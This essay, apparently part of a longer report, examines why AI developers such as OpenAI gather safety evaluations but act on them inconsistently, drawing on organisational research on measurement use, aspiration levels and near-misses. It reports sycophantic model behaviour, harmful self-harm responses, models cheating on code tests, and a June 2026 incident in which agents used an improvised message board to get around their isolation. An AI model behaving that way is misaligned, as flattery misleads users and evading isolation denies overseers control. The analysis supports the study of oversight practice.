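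That self-harm result is the best available test of OpenAI's promise to let a worrying signal block a launch. In the simulated conversations, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI also tested the new model with real users and did not observe an increase in bad responses. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

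This decision has some merit. OpenAI had deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult, so a failure rate of 9.9% is weak evidence about ordinary use, and the new model still did better on this test than ChatGPT's models from before June. But OpenAI does not state in the card how many real conversations it examined, and serious conversations about self-harm are rare. If the true rate of bad responses had tripled from 5 to 15 in every 10,000 conversations, a trial would need about 16,000 correctly labelled conversations in each group to detect the increase reliably. OpenAI had already promised in the May card to investigate disparities between offline and online results. It repeated the promise in almost the same words in the August card, without reporting what it had found.

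It is harder to tell whether testers' impressions now count for more. The safety sections of the May and August cards mention neither hands-on testers who objected to a launch nor volunteers who tried the model early. But OpenAI promised the volunteer phase only for some updates, and it would have little reason to announce that a tester had stopped an update. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from general use inside the company. These tests fit the 2025 promise, but OpenAI introduced them in response to the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability, so the sycophancy episode probably did not prompt them.

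Meanwhile, users kept pushing OpenAI in the other direction. The company planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it for paying customers after a backlash. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use, the measurement that had favoured HH, by 5% before the end of the year.

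A year later, OpenAI accepted worse scores to make a model less flattering. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less excessive praise. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures than the version released three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on a mental-health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7.

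OpenAI published those losses but no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. What prompted the update is also unclear. Arizona's attorney general had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily accommodating. The lawsuit could have hastened the update, but OpenAI may well have started work on it before then.

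### The case for trusting metrics

The GPT-4o case is weak evidence that companies should listen to their testers, because people remember the time the testers were right more readily than the times they were wrong. Lambert points out that odd models are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, or whether anything is. A company that shelved every model that felt slightly off to somebody would probably have delayed many good ones.

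People also disagree about what they see. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* found Reddit users divided in 2026 over whether ChatGPT still flattered them. Its reporter told the chatbot that social media had made people happier, and it agreed in part. When she said the opposite in a new conversation, it replied, "Broadly, yes." One reader might call these answers mildly sycophantic, while another might think the second claim is better supported. A tester who prefers a dry manner may also mistake warmth for a fault.

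Automated grading can be more accurate than human review. For GPT-5, OpenAI had both a grading model with web search and human reviewers judge whether factual claims were correct. The two agreed 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, the grading model tended to have identified more real errors than the reviewers had.

These are good reasons not to judge a model by one person's impression, but weaker reasons to ignore that impression, because a metric covers only what somebody thought to measure. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, and argues that it is easy to believe so many measurements are complete. In April 2025 they did not include sycophancy. Favourable maths and coding scores could not show that the testers were wrong, because those scores did not measure what the testers had noticed.

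### Three ways to decide

A company could let any one signal block a launch. This rule would have stopped HH, but it becomes unworkable as the number of checks grows. If each check wrongly raises an alarm about 5% of harmless updates, and the checks are independent, 20 checks will block

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of harmless updates. With 100 checks, almost none would get through. Staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms or stop adding tests. The rule makes more sense for a few well-understood tests of severe harm, such as those behind the capability thresholds in safety frameworks.

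A company can also weigh all the evidence together, which is roughly what OpenAI did. The result depends on how well the company understands each signal. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers complain about 60 of the faulty updates and 180 of the 900 sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. Now suppose the update also passes an A/B test. If the company believes that 90% of sound updates pass this test but only 30% of faulty ones do, it will expect 162 of the 180 sound updates and 18 of the 60 faulty ones to pass. Its estimate of the chance of a fault therefore falls back to 10%, the same as before the testers complained.

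But if users enjoy the fault, faulty updates will pass the A/B test as often as sound ones, and the chance stays at 25%. The company can weigh the evidence carefully and still reach the wrong answer by misjudging what a favourable A/B test means. Pressure to launch makes that mistake more likely, since a manager who wants to release an update can always give the testers' remarks a little less weight. OpenAI promised in 2025 to let testers' impressions block a launch but did not specify how strong those impressions must be.

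A company could instead require someone to investigate a serious doubt before launch. The testers would only need to describe what bothers them well enough for a colleague to check it, not prove that the model is faulty. For HH, the colleague could have written some bad business ideas, shown them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each endorsed them. If the old version endorsed 20% and the new one 40%, the formula for the A/B test gives a sample size of about 80 ideas per version. One person who knew what to look for could probably find a fault that common in a day or two.

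This rule seems best for doubts about behaviour, though it can't catch a fault that no tester notices. A small test also wouldn't settle a doubt about a rare harm. The rule needs a named person to decide which doubts are serious, a deadline, and a default if the investigation is inconclusive. OpenAI already has a similar default for security alarms, where staff must stop the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. Doubts about a model's personality rarely need a 30-minute deadline, but the same default would have prevented HH from being released on the basis of its ratings. In August 2026, it would have required OpenAI to explain the conflicting self-harm results before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT users.

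## Why do organisations collect measurements and not act on them?

In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT users, although its self-harm result was worse than its predecessor's, and promised to find out why. Many organisations measure a problem and then carry on much as before. Researchers were studying this habit in companies, city governments and space agencies long before chatbots existed, and some of their explanations make it seem more sensible.

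### What counts as using a measurement

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, tried to work out what people mean when they say that somebody has "used" research. She described seven meanings in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later researchers usually reduce them to three:

- In *instrumental* use, somebody acts directly on a finding to solve a problem.
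- In *conceptual* use, a finding changes how people understand a subject without settling any particular decision.
- In *symbolic* use, people cite a finding to support a position they already hold for other reasons. They may also point to research in progress as a reason to do nothing yet.

Suppose a test shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice late in long conversations. The company could retrain the model, which would be instrumental use. Its engineers might instead start to think of long conversations as risky, and a year later design a new product differently. Or its lobbyists could quote the result to support a law they already wanted.

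Instrumental use of research roughly matches what a trigger does, and symbolic use includes justification. Conceptual use, in which research helps officials understand a problem, does neither and may be the most common of the three. In *Carrie Conaway recommends research for policy's sake*, Conaway discusses an earlier paper in which Weiss argued that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Conaway, who has spent her career trying to connect research with policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

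If AI developers are similar, counting triggers will understate the influence of public benchmarks. An engineer who read about a benchmark for cheating on code tests might check a model for cheating two years later without remembering the benchmark. But this idea is almost impossible to disprove, so researchers whose benchmarks were neglected can take too much comfort from it.

### Why organisations gather more than they use

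*Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (Martha Feldman and James March, 1981) begins with behaviour that makes little sense if organisations gather information only to make decisions. Organisations collect information that has no bearing on any decision, and collect more after they have decided. They ignore much of the information they asked for and still complain that they don't have enough.

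Organisations collect measurements they don't act on partly because it is safer for a manager to ask for too much information than too little. If a decision goes wrong, critics will ask why the manager didn't know some crucial fact, but hardly anyone criticises a manager for requesting a fact that turned out to be useless. Managers also seldom have to pay for these reports from their own budgets.

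Organisations also gather information to watch for surprises. Most of it will never lead to action, but it can still be worth collecting, just as a smoke alarm can be worth having even if it never goes off. A developer that runs 300 tests on a new model and acts on the results of four may be using its tests well.

Managers also sometimes have good reason to ignore the information they receive, because the people who supply it often want a particular decision. A safety team that wants to delay a launch and a product team that wants to go ahead can both find numbers to support their case.

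Feldman and March's best-known explanation is that collecting information is symbolic. People expect competent managers to base decisions on evidence, so asking for evidence makes a manager look competent. The management blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises their argument as saying that people judge a decision-maker's competence by the volume of information, whether or not it affects the choice. This need not be cynical, since employees and customers may accept a hard decision more readily if they can see that someone studied the question first.

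Feldman and March did not measure how much each explanation contributes, and from outside, an organisation that measures to watch for surprises looks much like one that measures for display. One way to tell them apart is to ask beforehand what result would make anyone act. When a researcher asked her colleagues whether they would withdraw their product over bad scores, nobody replied, so they had no agreed result that would make them act. They may not have thought about it, but until they did, the scores were of little use except to show that they had measured something.

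### When a score is bad enough to act on

A score prompts action only if somebody considers it unsatisfactory. In a review of how organisations learn, Levitt and March (1988) write that organisations change their routines depending particularly on how they evaluate outcomes against their targets. Richard Cyert and James March had set out this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that companies have an *aspiration level*, the result they would regard as satisfactory, and mostly start looking for a remedy when they fall below it, rather than constantly looking for the best possible course. Researchers now call this performance feedback theory.

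An organisation sets its aspiration level partly by its own past results and partly by those of its peers. In a simple version,

$$A = wH + (1-w)S$$

where *H* is the level suggested by its own history, *S* is the average of its peers, and *w* is the weight it gives to history.

Suppose two companies test how often their new models refuse dangerous requests, and both models score 80%. Their competitors average 82%. Each company judges its score against its own history, which for now means its previous model's score, and against its competitors' average, giving the two equal weight.

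| | Previous model | Peers | Aspiration level | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 72% | 82% | 77% | 80% | 3 points above |
| Company B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 80% | 6 points below |

Companies A and B each have a model that goes along with one dangerous request in five, so their users face the same danger. But company A congratulates its safety team, while company B starts an investigation.

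Company B can also become less alarmed without fixing the problem. Suppose it updates its historical level after each test by averaging the old level with the latest score. If its models keep scoring 80%, the historical level falls from 90% to 85% and then to 82.5%. With its peers still at 82%, its aspiration level falls from 86% to 83.5% and then to 82.25%. The shortfall has shrunk from 6 points to 2.25, although the models are no safer.

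Henrich Greve tested the theory on American radio stations in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998). Changing format, for instance from rock to news, is a big risk for a station. Greve found that stations became less likely to change format as their performance rose, and that the likelihood fell more steeply once performance exceeded their aspiration level.

But a bad result can also make an organisation less bold. In 1981 Barry Staw and colleagues argued that a severe threat can lead leaders to tighten control and fall back on what they know. Cyert and March pointed out that even a less threatened organisation tends to look for a remedy close to the symptom and to its current practice. Company B would probably try a new filter or a new line in the model's standing instructions before it questioned its training methods.

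Cyert and March also thought that organisations deal with conflicting goals one at a time. If company B is below its revenue target as well, it may work on revenue first and leave the safety score for later.

This theory helps explain why a new benchmark can be easy to ignore. A company has no earlier results on it, and no peers to compare itself with until several competitors have taken the test. Gender Shades made that comparison possible from the start by naming three competitors. By contrast, a company sets a written capability threshold in advance, and the threshold doesn't drift downwards as staff get used to bad results, although the company can still rewrite it.

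### What managers pay attention to

In *Why Public Managers Use Performance Information*, Kroll (2012) compared official statistics with other kinds of feedback in German city governments. In 2011 he surveyed the heads of eight kinds of division, from finance to youth welfare, in all 130 cities with county status. Of the 954 managers he contacted, 29.8% replied. They rated their sources of information on a scale from 1 to 7.

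| Source | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Talks with customers or the people a service is for | 5.18 |
| Informal talks with civil servants | 5.10 |
| Internal documents | 5.00 |
| Formal meetings with civil servants | 4.91 |
| Talks with interest groups, citizens and media | 4.30 |
| Performance data on inputs, such as money spent | 4.24 |
| Performance data on outputs | 3.85 |
| Written inquiries from interest groups or customers | 3.66 |
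| Local media | 3.22 |
| Performance data on quality | 3.06 |
| Performance data on outcomes | 2.54 |

When Kroll grouped the sources, talks with insiders averaged 5.01, documents 4.79, feedback from outsiders 3.85 and performance reports 3.49. *The Other Type of Performance Information* (Kroll, 2013), the published article from this work, calls everything except the reports "nonroutine feedback" and concludes that managers prefer it.

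That conclusion is weaker than the figures suggest, because Kroll asked different questions about the two kinds of information. He asked how regularly managers used performance data to make decisions, but how important the other sources were for providing feedback relevant to decisions. A manager could sincerely rate talks with customers as very important but hold only two a year. Comparisons between different kinds of conversation are more reliable because he asked the same question about each, though Kroll suspects that some managers still rated customers highly because public servants are supposed to.

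There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the managers who filled in the survey probably use systematic performance measures more than German city managers in general do. Kroll asked managers who hadn't taken part for their reasons, and 36.6% of the 164 who answered said they didn't work with such measures.

The low rating for data on outcomes, meaning what a service achieves for people, may be partly because there is less of it to use. German performance reports contain much more information about inputs and outputs. AI developers also find it difficult to measure how their users fare.

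Conversation does not seem to replace data. Managers who valued feedback from outsiders also used performance reports slightly more, while those who valued written documents may have used them slightly less. These links were weak, and managers' use of other information sources explained only about 4% of the variation in how much they used the reports. Statistics can also reach a manager by word of mouth, as when an assistant reads the report and mentions the worrying part. Weiss called this gradual spread "knowledge creep". Managers who are surveyed about where they get their information will name the conversation as the source, even when the information came from a report.

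### Why some managers use data and others don't

*The Big Question for Performance Management* (Moynihan and Pandey, 2010) examines what predicts the use of performance data among senior managers in American local government. Managers used the data more where it was readily available, where the organisation's culture was open to innovation and where they had more flexibility. Those with a stronger motivation to serve the public also used it more.

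Kroll did not find the same effect of culture. In his survey, there was no statistically significant link between managers seeing their city as innovative and using performance reports, but managers who saw their city that way relied more on talks with colleagues. The two surveys covered different countries and asked managers about their own habits, so either result could depend on local circumstances or on what people like to say about themselves.

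The two studies agree more about professional contacts. Kroll found that managers who regularly exchanged ideas with colleagues in other cities made more use of performance reports, feedback from outsiders and talks with insiders. No other factor Kroll tested was linked to more than one of these sources. Moynihan and Pandey found a similar but only marginally significant link between involvement in professional communities and the use of performance data.

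Kroll also found that managers' attitudes mattered more than the quality of the data. Managers used performance information when they thought well of it and when the colleagues closest to them did too. Those who had helped to choose or adjust a measure used it more. Kroll interprets this to mean that enthusiastic managers improve the data, which then becomes more useful to them. But a single survey can't show that the enthusiasm came first, because good data may also make managers enthusiastic.

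Making managers report data seems to be less effective. *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?* (Moynihan and Lavertu, 2016) examined laws that require American federal agencies to collect performance information in the expectation that managers will use it. According to Kroll's account of an earlier version of this research, managers who took part in the required routines were more likely to comply with reporting standards, but not more likely to use the data to improve anything. A company that orders every team to report a safety score each month may get the reports on time but see little use made of them.

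Organisations can also fail to act on measurements because the results carry no consequences. Researchers who studied Norwegian ministries, also cited by Kroll, described the use of results to reward or punish agencies as the "Achilles heel" of the system. England's ambulance services did respond to their targets, but their managers could lose their jobs.

### Near-misses and the comfort of a lucky escape

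People may also fail to act on a measurement because they read a warning as good news. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, such as when a faulty valve leaks gas on a calm day and the gas drifts away from the flames.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had saved it from a serious problem. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. They evidently judged the outcome more than the decisions behind it.

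In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. Those who knew about earlier near-misses were more likely to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the statistical risk a person calculates from the risk they feel. They concluded that near-misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability.

It can be rational to worry a little less after an escape. Suppose an engineer thinks that a fault has either a 5% or a 30% chance of causing harm each time it occurs, and considers the two equally likely. The expected risk is then 17.5%. After one harmless occurrence, the chance that the fault is the more dangerous kind falls to

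$$\frac{0.5\times 0.70}{0.5\times 0.70+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 42\%$$

and the expected risk falls to about 15.6%. One lucky escape therefore justifies only a small reduction. If the engineer already knows that the risk is 30%, it justifies none.

People make the same mistake about their own homes. ASIS's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 people, many of them MBA students, decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new house in a hurricane-prone area. Some were told nothing about earlier near-misses, some were told of one the year before, and others of near-misses in each of the past three seasons. According to the researchers, people seem to mistake the luck of a near-miss for a sign of resilience.

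How people interpret a near-miss strongly affects whether they prepare for the next hazard. Researchers writing on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, distinguish a "resilient" near-miss, which people see as a disaster they avoided, from a "vulnerable" one, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. People who see their experience the first way are less likely to prepare. Drawing attention to the harm that could have happened counteracts this. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, notes that they are almost the only people who routinely treat near-misses as warnings before an accident, and not just afterwards.

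This research may help explain why OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue in June 2026 after a monitor had flagged agents using an improvised message board. As far as the staff knew, the agents had harmed nobody. They may have had other reasons, and it is easy to recognise a near-miss after the disaster. But a report that agents had used a message board without permission would probably reassure more people than a report of the same event saying that agents had found a way around their isolation and could try the same on another company's systems.

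### Learning from rockets that fail

*Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) examined organisations that launch rockets into orbit, and compared how well each one's past successes and past failures predicted the results of its later launches. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer. How much they learned from a failure also depended on its size and on their earlier experience.

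This agrees well with the near-miss experiments. If people count a near miss as a success, and organisations learn little from success, they will learn little from near misses too. The two kinds of evidence also complement each other, since the rocket study used the records of real organisations and the experiments controlled what each participant knew.

Neither kind of evidence implies that organisations generally learn well from failure. A rocket explosion is hard to ignore and usually brings a formal investigation and money for repairs, which may account for much of the learning. An organisation that failed without an investigation might learn much less. And if Madsen and Desai are right that the size of the failure matters, small, frequent faults could go unrepaired even if together they do more harm than one disaster.

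### Scores and described findings

A score and a written description solve different problems for an organisation. *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) distinguishes *uncertainty*, where people lack information, from *equivocality*, where they disagree or are confused about what a situation means. Its models imply that a major problem for managers is a lack of clarity, not a lack of data.

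A company needs a number to find out whether its new model cheats on coding tests more often than the old one. But if testers say a model feels slightly off, another number may not help until they and the engineers have talked enough to know what to count.

Performance feedback theory also suggests that people usually need a comparison to judge a score as bad, but not to recognise a clearly described harm. Nobody needs to know the industry average to see that a coding assistant should not delete a user's tests. A vague description, however, such as "It seems patronising", leaves people free to decide that the problem is small.

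Whether an organisation acts on a finding also depends on who supplies it. Kroll cites research by Robert Rich and Cheol Oh, who found that decision-makers prefer information from inside their organisation even when they consider the external information valid and reliable. People trust colleagues who share their goals, and colleagues are more likely to confirm what they already think. If this holds at AI companies, they will resist an outside researcher's finding more than the same finding from a member of staff. It would also give internal evaluations an advantage over public benchmarks regardless of which test is better, especially if the people who must act on the result helped to design the test.

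### How far this applies to software companies

These predictions come from organisations that differ from AI developers in important ways. AI developers can lose users to a competitor with a better product, and they can test two versions of a model on a million people and see the results within days. German cities don't lose residents to competitors with better youth services, and their managers can't test policies that way. Moynihan and Pandey also studied public managers. Greve's radio stations did compete, but they change format rarely and publicly, whereas an AI developer can make small changes to a model every week.

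OpenAI trusted an A/B test over its testers when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which is the opposite of the preference Kroll reports. Software companies rely on such tests every day, so their managers may trust numbers more than city managers do. OpenAI's managers may also have followed the test because, as Feldman and March would suggest, a decision based on a good A/B result is easier to defend later than a launch delayed because a tester felt uneasy.

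Some of the research should carry over better, because managers everywhere have limited attention, judge results by comparison and want to appear competent. NASA staff rated lucky managers about as generously as students did, so technical experience probably doesn't protect much against the near-miss effect. The result about rockets may be the least transferable, because everyone involved in a launch soon knows whether it reached orbit, while a company may never learn that its chatbot has encouraged a delusion.

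Software companies can repeat a close call more easily than rocket builders can. Engineers can't launch the same damaged rocket 1,000 times to see how often it survives, but an AI developer can put a model back into a copy of the situation as often as it likes, as Anthropic did with one of its security incidents. If the model does something dangerous in most of the repeats, it is hard to see a harmless outcome as anything but luck.
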